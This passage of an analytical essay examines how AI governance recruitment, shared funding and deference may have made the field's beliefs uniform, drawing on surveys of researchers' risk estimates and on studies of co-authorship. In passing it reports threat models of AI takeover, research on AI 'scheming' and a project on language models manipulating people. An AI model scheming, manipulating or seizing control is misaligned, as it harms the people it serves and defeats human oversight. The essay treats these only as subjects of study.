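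Until recently, most people who heard about the field were not attracted to it. David Krueger, a professor of AI at Montreal, told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics used to write off work on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A student who stayed interested despite that reputation was probably already unusually open to the idea. Brundage's reading-list test of 2017 had a similar but milder effect, because he told readers to judge their fit by whether the literature bored them.

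In a 2023 working paper, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argued that from the beginning the public and new recruits had heard mainly about global poverty, while the core of the movement was concerned with AI and existential risk. Columbia's introductory fellowship began with charities and moved on to AI, which fits her account, but the teachers may simply have started with the idea that was easiest to grasp. The syllabus listed the later topics, and 80,000 Hours openly recommended AI work.

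Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts in which people suggested playing down a project's link to effective altruism or not mentioning it. Stanford's AI group also left the movement out of its emails. Omitting the label probably brings in some people it would have put off, so it may widen the range of beliefs among new recruits. But those recruits also know less about who is recruiting them.

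### Whom selectors prefer

Few of the programmes asked for particular beliefs in writing. The clearest example is the 2022 eligibility wording for Open Philanthropy's policy fellowship, which invited people who shared the organisation's interest in global catastrophic risks. A preference for familiar people is more common and harder to see. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that when a stranger applies, "now I have to vet you", and that it is much easier to choose someone he already knows. He was talking about effort, but the people an AI safety researcher already knows are more likely than strangers to share his views.

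The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, formally requires new members to have earned the trust of existing members, usually through their posts on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

A small preference matters more as competition for places grows. Suppose assessors score applications, the scores follow a bell curve, and believers score a fifth of a standard deviation higher because they use familiar terms and cite familiar papers. A cutoff that admits half of the doubters would admit 58% of the believers, a small difference. A cutoff that admits 2% of the doubters would admit about 3.2% of the believers, making them 1.6 times as likely to get a place. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and LawAI's rose nearly tenfold in one. A programme could therefore become more selective about belief without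 changing its criteria or its assessors.

Selectors may also prefer certain methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that AI safety fellowships train junior researchers effectively but reflect the field's "methodological insularity". It recommends new tracks for research on human participants, who receive little attention in a field dominated by technical work. The complaint applies better to programmes such as MATS than to GovAI, which has named history, sociology and law among useful backgrounds. Still, a preference for one method can bring in one set of beliefs, because a person who wants to interview welfare claimants about an algorithm will probably ask different questions about AI from one who wants to model a race between companies.

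Employers can also select for shared beliefs deliberately. An organisation that studies dangerous capabilities may fear that employees who are less worried about AI risk will use what they learn to speed AI up. It could therefore turn down the applicant who disagrees most, even if it sincerely wants disagreement among its staff.

### Deference

People defer when they accept a view because someone they trust holds it. Everyone does this because nobody can check every claim, and a newcomer would be foolish to dismiss the opinion of experienced researchers. Deference becomes a problem when many people defer to the same few. A student who asks ten people in the field how dangerous AI is, and hears ten similar answers, may think she has ten pieces of evidence, but she has at most two if eight of those people were repeating the other two.

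Members of the movement have worried about this for years. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the EA Forum, describes people who are confused by the arguments "but walk away regardless believing the conclusions". The post says that bad arguments attract the wrong people and lead to useless work, but also gives reasons why this may matter less than it seems, such as that people can perhaps do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI is dangerous. That is plausible for a conference organiser but much less so for a governance researcher who has to advise a government on whether to delay a new model, because that advice depends on how likely the danger is.

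*How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* makes the same complaint about careers. After meeting the founder of an AI safety career service at a conference in Boston in 2022, its author came to worry about organisations that guide people into new careers without explaining the reasoning. The author accepts that this probably works well in the short term, but argues that in the long term it fills the movement with people who cannot notice when the reasoning stops applying. The author proposes teaching newcomers the movement's three-part test, and building their trust in their own judgement, before anyone encourages them to change fields.

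Teaching recruits to argue back would slow recruitment down. A recruiter who thinks AGI may arrive in three years will be reluctant to spend a year on that, so believing that time is short makes that belief harder to examine. CEA has seen the problem and turned down student organisers because of it. Researchers have seen it too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field what the field had got wrong, and advised them not to defer to others.

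### Who leaves

People who stop agreeing with a group can stay and argue, stay and keep quiet, or leave. Émile Torres, who left, told Hendrix that they had spent ten years in a cluster of movements that includes effective altruism and longtermism, and that much of their work then was on AI safety. Torres now works on AI ethics and is among the movement's harshest critics. Each such departure makes the remaining group more uniform, even if no one who stays changes their mind. If half of the ten doubters in the invented example left, believers would rise from 80% to 89% of the group.

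Leaving is harder when colleagues are also friends. According to Transformer, some researchers in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and socialise online only with one another. If they change their minds about AI, they can lose friends, partners and homes as well as jobs. This could lead doubters to leave, or to stay and keep quiet. In either case, a survey that recorded only stated opinions would find more agreement.

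Friendship can also keep people in effective altruism who never fully agreed with its ideas. Ahmed said that before she began the study, she used to meet people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." If many recruits are like that, the group's beliefs are less uniform than its critics think, though members with doubts may say little about them.

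### A common funder

Most of these programmes have depended on one source of money. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on what the funder calls "navigating transformative AI". Such a funder can produce conformity without giving orders or objecting to anyone's opinions. Applicants propose what they think it will support. Programmes whose alumni do work the funder values get their grants renewed, and the others shrink. Over several rounds, the surviving programmes will share more of the funder's view of the problem.

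In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the fullest argument about the worldview behind the funding. They were criticising their own field, as Cremer worked at FHI and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the study of existential risk. It combined strong longtermism with total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise total well-being) and transhumanism (the view that there is value in exploring forms of life beyond the human). They pointed out that, under Bostrom's definitions, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. They thought few people would accept that.

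Their evidence that the approach was unrepresentative was patchy, as they partly acknowledged. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. They had no survey of the general public's views on the approach as a whole, and called for one. As evidence that the approach was dominant, they noted that two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper with a different approach had 24. But Bostrom's papers were five and sixteen years older, so they had had more time to be cited.

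Cremer and Kemp wrote that the worldview "appears to resonate with key funders", and gave Holden Karnofsky's essays on the "most important century" as an example. They counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants on potential risks from AI by December 2021, and noted that not all of it concerned existential risk. They were claiming only that the funder's views seemed to match the field's leading ideas. The funder could have chosen people who agreed with it, or the field's writers could have persuaded the funder. Open Philanthropy's leaders had been reading Bostrom's arguments for years, so both probably happened. Cremer and Kemp (2024) made a sharper political charge in *Democratising Risk*, a book version of the paper, saying that the approach served the interests of elites who were themselves adding to existential risk.

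Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that there was "a strong recruitment effort" with money behind it that funneled scientists and policy people into one ideology. He said that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. That figure looks too high for Horizon alone, which spent less than half as much in total in 2023.

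Some facts count against a strong version of the funding argument. Cremer published her criticism while working at FHI, which by the authors' count had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published an article on the field's insularity that named Coefficient as part of the problem. Ahmed also found that some computer science professors used FTX Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and did not look into the beliefs behind the money. These examples don't show whether less prominent researchers dropped sceptical projects before applying for funding.

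Outsiders also find it hard to distinguish the movement from its funder. In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, a member of the movement asked for a clearer public account of the relationship. He had just learned that in mid-2025 Coefficient Giving had disbanded its team for comparing global catastrophic risks, apparently without an announcement, though he said he might have missed one. Such a team is one way a funder might question its own priorities.

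### What fifty similar opinions are worth

Agreement matters most when people rely on a group's judgement, for example on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Suppose each of n people makes an estimate with some error, and every error has the same variance, σ². If the errors are unrelated, the average of the n estimates has variance σ²/n, so a larger group gives a better answer. If any two people's errors have correlation ρ, because they read the same books or asked the same experts, the variance of the average is larger:

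σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

Setting this equal to σ²/m and solving for m gives the number of independent opinions that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fifty people with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to about 3 people with unrelated errors (m = 50 ÷ 15.7). If ρ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to between 8 and 9. Hiring more people like them hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.3. Five outsiders with unrelated errors would count for more than all 50.

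Nobody has measured ρ for AI governance, so these figures only illustrate how fast a group's independent judgement can shrink. The formula also applies only to making estimates. Fifty people who share every belief can still write fifty memos, brief fifty offices and catch one another's arithmetic errors. But others rely on the field's estimates. Ahmed describes organisations close to the community that run surveys on AI risk and pass the results to journalists and policymakers. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the community's reasoning about catastrophe has shaped the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish.

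After FTX collapsed, some members of the movement thought that a more varied community would have noticed the danger to its second-largest source of money. Others replied that judging a company's finances takes different skills from studying human extinction, and that members had spent far more hours on extinction. The reply is partly right, but many grantees had made plans on the shared assumption that the money was safe, so the same mistake harmed many of them at once.

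Transformer gives an example from technical research. Scientists compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what chimpanzees did. They warned that a small, close set of authors who already expected dangerous AI might similarly over-interpret their results. They wanted stricter methods because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

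Stricter methods might help even if recruitment doesn't change. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a response to Ahmed and her co-authors, proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish their materials and let others verify their claims. Outsiders could then check a close community's work without belonging to it. This would be harder for governance research than for experiments, because nobody can rerun a forecast of how governments will behave in an AI race.

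### The replies

New fields are started by people who believe in them, and the critics' own field is an example. Jenna Burrell, who edited the First Monday issue with Metcalf, told Hendrix that papers about power in the AI industry had been hard to publish, so she asked around for them and the contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf proudly called this "supportive" peer review. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly worked within their own group, with only fragile links between the two.

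This reply works better for 2017, when a handful of people at FHI were trying to start something, than for 2025, when GovAI alone took on 74 people. It also overlooks that in AI governance the same small network often supplied the introduction, the training, the grant and the job, so a recruit could advance far in the field without having to convince a sceptic. By contrast, someone starting a new academic subject normally has to persuade a university department and a general research council, where many people don't care about it.

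Defenders can also point to the lack of other employers, which clears the recruiters of having pushed rivals aside but made their preferences matter more. According to Transformer's article, the field "labored almost alone for close to a decade", federal agencies had little interest in such work, and a small pool of people naturally became close-knit. A doubter whom FHI found unconvincing in 2018 had few other places to study the governance of very advanced AI. She could have worked on privacy or automated decisions, where others were hiring, but her doubts would then have been missing from the discussion of advanced AI.

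The most important reply is that recruits may agree because the arguments are good. Cremer and Kemp concede the principle, writing that the number of people who hold a view does not indicate whether it is right. The formula also allows for this, because ρ measures shared errors, so agreement on a correct answer carries no penalty. Nearly all physicists accept the conservation of energy, for example, and nobody thinks physics departments should therefore recruit people who doubt it.

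Physicists' agreement on a law is convincing because people tried hard to disprove it and failed, and because students who arrive without the belief come to accept it at much the same rate everywhere. A comparable test for AI governance would be to give the strongest arguments and objections to able people who had shown no interest in the subject, and see what they concluded. If most of them moved towards the recruits' beliefs, the selection would have done little harm, since it would only have admitted first the people who were quickest to see the point. If they didn't, the agreement inside the field would look more like a product of who had joined. People who leave an outreach event convinced but confused are evidence against the view that good reasons produced the agreement, even if there are many of them.

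The movement's defenders can draw their best argument from later events. Ahmed told Overthink that many sceptics suddenly became very concerned after ChatGPT. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Governments have held summits on it, and legislators in California wrote a bill aimed at catastrophic harm. The early recruits had anticipated a concern that many others came to share, which a group that only talked to itself would have been less likely to do.

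How strong this evidence is depends on where the new concern came from. Ahmed attributes part of it to the community's own think tanks, surveys and funding. If so, the later opinions are not independent of the earlier ones. People also use "safety" to mean different things. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the California bill, which dealt with mass casualties and huge financial losses, with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which defines a safe system as one that doesn't discriminate. People can cooperate on AI safety without agreeing on what it means, so a minister who supports it may share none of the recruits' prior beliefs.

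Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the community raised the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal. On that view, public worry grew while the group that had predicted it stayed narrow. The best independent support for the recruits' beliefs would therefore come from people who became concerned after seeing what AI systems did, and who had never joined a reading group, held one of the fellowships or received a grant from the same funder.

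## What the recruits believed and studied

There is only limited survey evidence on whether recruiters filled AI governance with people who thought alike. The closest surveys covered researchers at the organisations that hired recruits, but they were small and mixed people who worked on governance with people who worked on technical safety. The most useful ones date from 2020 to 2022, just before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. Most respondents thought that AI posed a serious risk to humanity, but they disagreed about how large the risk was and how a catastrophe would happen.

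### The chance of a catastrophe

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) grew partly out of FHI's summer fellowship. In August 2020 the team wrote to 135 prominent researchers at organisations such as FHI, CSET, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The list also included people less close to the movement, such as researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Of the 135, 75 (56%) replied. The team wanted answers only from people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. This was sensible for such a hard question, but it made respondents more likely to agree that the risk was serious, because anyone who had dismissed the subject early would not have qualified.

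In May 2021, Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people at MIRI, FHI, Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, DeepMind and a Berkeley research centre. He received 44 replies (38%), which he reported in *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021).

| Survey | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
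| Clarke and colleagues | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger | A drastically worse future because of too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers wanted | 30% | about 40% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Estimates in the 2020 survey ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. One person who explained their answers to Bensinger gave about 2% to both questions, and another gave 98% and 96%.

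Bensinger's figures were higher than those of the 2020 survey by Clarke and his co-authors, though they should have been lower, because the 2020 survey also counted misuse of AI and wars that AI made possible. One reason is that 5 of the 27 respondents who named their employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% on his second question, but the mean was still 28% among people who named some other employer. Bensinger also pointed out that the 2020 form offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. His own respondents may have known that he thought the risk was high. With samples this small, differences in wording and in who was asked could easily move the median by a factor of two, so neither survey gives a precise figure for what a typical researcher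 believed.

Researchers could also be wrong about how much they agreed. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of losing much of the future's value because some technical safety problem went unsolved. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted his description (58%) answered above 10%.

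One respondent to the 2020 survey said they felt uneasy about answering it honestly. They had put 65% on things they expected "a bunch of reputable EAs" to put at only 10%, and they worried about making the community look strange. They felt pressure to give low estimates of the risk, the opposite of the pressure MacAskill had felt.

AI researchers in general gave answers closer to the recruits' than the criticism suggests. In a large survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from human-level AI between 5% and 10%. Clarke and his co-authors found a median of 10% for existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and other permanent losses, so the real gap may be even smaller. Such surveys may overstate concern among AI researchers in general, since people who think the question is silly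 are less likely to reply.

An older survey suggests that some of the difference predated the programmes. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed people with varying claims to AI expertise between 2012 and 2014, before the AI policy guide or FHI's governance programme existed. According to Astral Codex Ten, those in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, and those in ordinary technical research at around 7%. People who liked speculative questions were already more worried, so a field that looked for such people would have ended up with more worried members without changing anyone's mind.

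A machine-learning researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction but keeps working on image recognition may differ from a GovAI fellow less in her estimate of the risk than in what she thinks she should do about it. Whether someone changes careers over a modest probability depends on how much weight they give to future generations and whether they think one more researcher would help. Surveys that collect only probability estimates don't measure either of these.

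### Which catastrophe

The main purpose of the 2020 survey was to find out how respondents thought AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Clarke and his co-authors asked them to suppose that one had happened and to divide 100% probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

In the scenario labelled "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to take over the world. Two more scenarios came from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually loses some of its influence over the future. In the other, training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and they turn on people once they are capable enough. The remaining two were a war that would not have become a catastrophe without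 AI, and deliberate misuse.

The median answers for the five scenarios were nearly equal, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Individual answers varied much more. Nearly all respondents (96%) gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, but each scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

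Clarke and colleagues also found that respondents' answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the figure would have been about 28 points. They therefore disagreed between a third and two thirds as much as they would have with complete polarisation. The median respondent also reported low confidence, choosing 2 on a scale from 0 (a random guess) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die).

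The median respondent assigned half of their probability to the three scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control, and the other half to war, to misuse, and to other scenarios that mostly had no public write-up. A recruit who expected war between people using AI would want different policies from one who expected AI systems to take control, though both would have said that AI might cause a catastrophe.

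Clarke and his co-authors found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in AI safety or governance. This is evidence against the idea that the field simply passed on Bostrom's best-known scenario. But respondents had to remember what they used to think, and some may have lowered this estimate only because other scenarios now seemed more likely to come first. Most of the rival scenarios had become prominent in the previous four years, largely through blog posts by people in the same community, so many respondents may have changed their views in the same direction because they read the same authors.

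The EA Survey can't measure changes in belief any better, because comparing more engaged members with less engaged ones doesn't show whether engagement changed people's views or people who already held those views became more engaged. Telling these apart would require surveying the same people more than once.

Disagreement among respondents also doesn't prove that their judgement was independent. If σ² is again the variance of each person's error and ρ the correlation between any two, the variance that a survey would be expected to find among their answers is

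σ² × (1 − ρ)

because an error that everyone shares moves all the answers together and adds nothing to the spread. A standard deviation of 20 points could come from people whose errors are typically 20 points and unrelated. It could equally come from people whose errors are typically 24 points with a correlation of 0.3. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know the right answer, or to ask a second group who had come to the subject by some other route.

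### How soon, and what to do

The surveys contain less information about timing. In the 2020 survey, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10% at any time and 5% within 50 years. These medians come from separate questions, so the difference between them is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many respondents thought much of the danger lay beyond 2070. The belief that the danger would come soon was a weaker part of the shared priors in 2020 than it became at 80,000 Hours five years later.

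In late 2022, Rethink Priorities ran the largest survey of people who knew about AI governance. Open Philanthropy commissioned it because the field seemed to lack a clear strategy. Of the people invited, 107 (47%) replied. Respondents described their "theory of victory", or the main plan by which humanity could safely get through the arrival of transformative AI. They also said how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and estimated the existential risk.

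Those answers would be a good test of whether the recruits agreed about policy. But Rethink Priorities shares the summary only with people who request access, and expects them to follow its rules on sharing, so the public debate about the field's conformity has gone on without it. One reader who was new to the field wrote that the list of goals and responses had shown them "how large the surface area is". A member of the survey team later warned that ChatGPT and other events had changed the available policy work so much that the report might seem to have odd omissions.

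The same person was pleased that two training programmes had put the report on their reading lists. Newcomers could therefore learn what established people thought of 53 policies while still forming their own opinions. This may make them more deferential, but not seeing those views might be worse. Clarke and his co-authors argued that survey results should be published because top researchers' views influence everyone else, so newcomers should at least see the full range. A student who knows that experts disagree has less reason to copy the first one she meets.

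Experts did largely agree about what AI companies should do. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues summarised a GovAI study in which experts from the companies, universities and civil society rated 50 practices that AI companies could adopt. A majority agreed with each practice except one. According to the full GovAI report, 51 of the 92 people invited replied (55%), and 98% of them supported measures such as risk assessments before release, outside audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

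The 98% agreement is weak evidence of conformity. The sample included company staff, whose employers would have to pay for these measures, and people can want outside audits for different reasons, whether they fear a takeover, fear terrorists, or want someone to check for bias. Respondents also didn't have to choose between the practices or say what they would give up for them. Agreement might have been lower if the survey had asked whether a company should delay a profitable model by a year.

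### What the fellows worked on

Beliefs may matter less than choice of subject, since a field that studies only one kind of danger can be narrow even if its members disagree about how likely that danger is. GovAI's research fellows choose their own topics with advice from a supervisor, so their choices depend partly on which subjects the supervisors know. GovAI lists these subjects in its calls for applicants. The table sorts the subjects in two calls by whose behaviour each is mainly about, with a separate row for subjects mainly about the technology.

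| Mainly about | GovAI, summer 2024 | GovAI, winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival countries | US–China relations; arms race dynamics | US–China relations |
| Lawmakers and regulators | EU policy | AI regulation |
| AI companies | none | Responsible development and release; corporate governance |
| The technology and its dangers | Forecasting AI progress | Forecasting AI progress; technical governance; governance of AI agents; threat modelling |
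| Total | 4 | 8 |

The 2027 list comes from GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. Rivalry between countries accounts for one in eight of its named subjects, down from half in the earlier list, and six of the eight concern companies or the technology itself. Neither list names discrimination, privacy or the treatment of workers. But both lists are only examples of what GovAI's staff and affiliates know, and a count of what fellows produced might look different. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), which announced that year's projects, says that some fellows entered entirely new territory while others extended earlier work.

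Partners choose some of the subjects on the applied track. In summer 2026, partners including the UK AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and an Oxford governance programme submitted projects. This probably makes the work more useful, and it also means fellows work on problems the existing network has already identified.

The recruits' projects were more varied than the lists of expertise suggest. During his GovAI fellowship in winter 2024, Jamie Bernardi, the co-founder of BlueDot Impact, helped write a paper on how societies can adapt to advanced AI, according to *Jamie Bernardi* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He then took a fellowship at IAPS to look for proposals governments could act on. People worried about jobs or fraud could work on adaptation as easily as people worried about extinction.

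*Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, published by the Cambridge fellowship ERA, lists projects on safety frameworks for future AI firms, on how language models might manipulate people, and on housing discrimination, the sort of present harm that critics accuse the field of ignoring. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a Warwick undergraduate who was vice-president of his university's effective altruism group. He studied whether a newer training method makes it cheaper to spread AI training across many sites, which matters for regulating AI by monitoring large data centres. Another fellow that summer had studied philosophy and social anthropology, and had researched mental health technology and feminist approaches to AI design. ERA still admitted people from the movement's student groups, but it did not require one background or one set of concerns.

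Published papers provide a larger sample. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from the two main conferences on the subject. The safety papers came from an earlier review and the publications of some individuals and 35 organisations, including GovAI, FHI, RAND and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The researchers used software to group papers with similar wording, then coded the risks and remedies by hand.

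Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers had concentrated on injustice and harms that had already occurred, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems. Both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Some of the contrast may come from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built the collections. They excluded any paper from the 35 organisations if it did not focus on AI safety, so work on present harms by the same people may not have counted. They acknowledge the danger of selection bias. They also pooled governance papers with technical ones, so a reader can't tell how far GovAI's work alone focused on future risks.

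### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, provides the strongest evidence that safety and ethics researchers keep apart. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics or security. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

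Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between was mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the links joined authors of the same kind. Given the sizes of the pure safety and pure ethics groups, the figure would have been about 50% if their members had chosen co-authors at random from the two groups.

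They also measured how easily one could reach an ethics author from a safety author through a chain of co-authors. To see what chance alone would produce, they kept the network fixed and randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels many times.

| Measure | Actual network | Labels dealt at random |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs joined by five steps or fewer | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest safety–ethics chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
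| The same, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortest safety–ethics chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row is good evidence of separation, since about a fifth fewer pairs were within reach than expected by chance. The other rows are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. It calls the links between the two fields fragile because they depend on a few people, but the random labels gave almost the same concentration, and most co-author networks rely heavily on a few prolific authors. The division into two camps is also less complete than the 83.1% implies. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had mixed scores, so specialists made up slightly less than half.

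Recruitment may not have caused the split between AI ethics and AI safety research. People usually write papers with colleagues in the same laboratory, who tend to share a discipline. Roytburg and Miller trace ethics research to critical theory and the social study of technology, and safety research to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a 2016 list of engineering problems. Two groups with such different training would rarely write together even without fellowships. They also publish at different conferences and often have different funders.

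The data also begin in 2020, several years after the movement began to steer people towards AI, so they don't allow a comparison of the field before and after. Conference papers leave out most of what governance recruits write, such as reports, law articles and briefings. A better test would take authors with the same degrees who started at the same time, and check whether those who had been through a fellowship or student group co-wrote with the other side less often than those who had not. If they did, it would still be unclear whether the fellowship or group had kept them apart or had admitted people who would never have worked with the other side.

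### Whether there are two camps

Some researchers think people need not choose between addressing present harms and preventing future catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) accepts that misaligned superhuman AI deserves attention, but argues that discussions of existential risk should also cover less powerful systems, including those already in use. A risk factor can make a disaster more likely, or make a society less able to cope with one, without causing the disaster itself. On this view, someone who studies how current systems spread falsehoods or concentrate power may be working on existential risk, even if they don't describe their work that way.

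The 2020 survey gives this argument some support from inside the field. Respondents rated the scenario in which AI systems pursue what is easy to measure about as likely as the one involving a hostile superintelligence. The first scenario resembles a complaint that ethics researchers make about current algorithms, for example when a company optimises for clicks and gets outrage.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it is an oversimplification that everyone in AI safety is committed to strong longtermism, or that AI ethics is only about fair algorithms. They think such stories survive because the two sides avoid discussing their differences. They recommend that both sides work on problems they share, and deliberately leave aside whether the communities or their philosophies can be reconciled, a question they say would need anthropological or sociological research.

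The two sides still quarrel even though their subjects overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves define the quarrel as a struggle over scarce resources such as public attention and funding. Venkatasubramanian worried that Congress might legislate on AI only once, and that worry applies even if biased algorithms and dangerous future models are connected. The false-binary argument also works better for some subjects than others. Rules requiring outside audits could serve both sides, but research on verifying a treaty about data centres does little for someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected.

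If the two camps overlap as much as these writers believe, recruits could have worked on present harms and remained true to their reasons for joining. That would narrow the charge against the recruiters, though the subjects GovAI names in its calls suggest it seldom encouraged such work.

### Recruits who disagreed

Some of the doubts about the movement's standard arguments came from people it had recruited or promoted. Clarke and his co-authors wrote that others had criticised the original scenarios of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that the alternatives were mostly blog posts without the rigour of a reviewed publication. They referred readers to Ben Garfinkel, Richard Ngo and Tom Adamczewski for more on this. Garfinkel had come from Dafoe's group at Yale and now directs GovAI. Ngo had criticised the movement's career advice in 2019, but Cambridge's organisers still had him write the curriculum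 for their AI safety course.

A researcher who collected published estimates noted that several well-known figures, including Garfinkel, Toby Ord and Paul Christiano, had also given lower estimates than the typical answer in Bensinger's survey, though the questions differed. Bensinger's result was roughly the fourth highest of about 15 published estimates. If these people were under pressure to sound alarmed, it had little effect on their estimates, and Garfinkel went on to lead the field's main training programme despite being less alarmed.

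Garfinkel and Ngo questioned particular arguments but kept working on advanced AI, so their cases are evidence that the field tolerated disagreement about how the danger would arise. Cremer went further and, while at FHI, attacked the worldview behind the field and the field's dependence on a few funders. None of the three cases shows how the field would treat a junior applicant who thought the danger was imaginary, and such a person would probably not have been on Clarke's list or Bensinger's.

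The respondent who gave about 2% to both of Bensinger's questions came closest. This person explained that the low answers did not come from doubting that AGI would arrive, and put the chance of humanity achieving it at about 94%. The remark is anonymous, like most of the recorded doubts from people who were not yet well known in the field.
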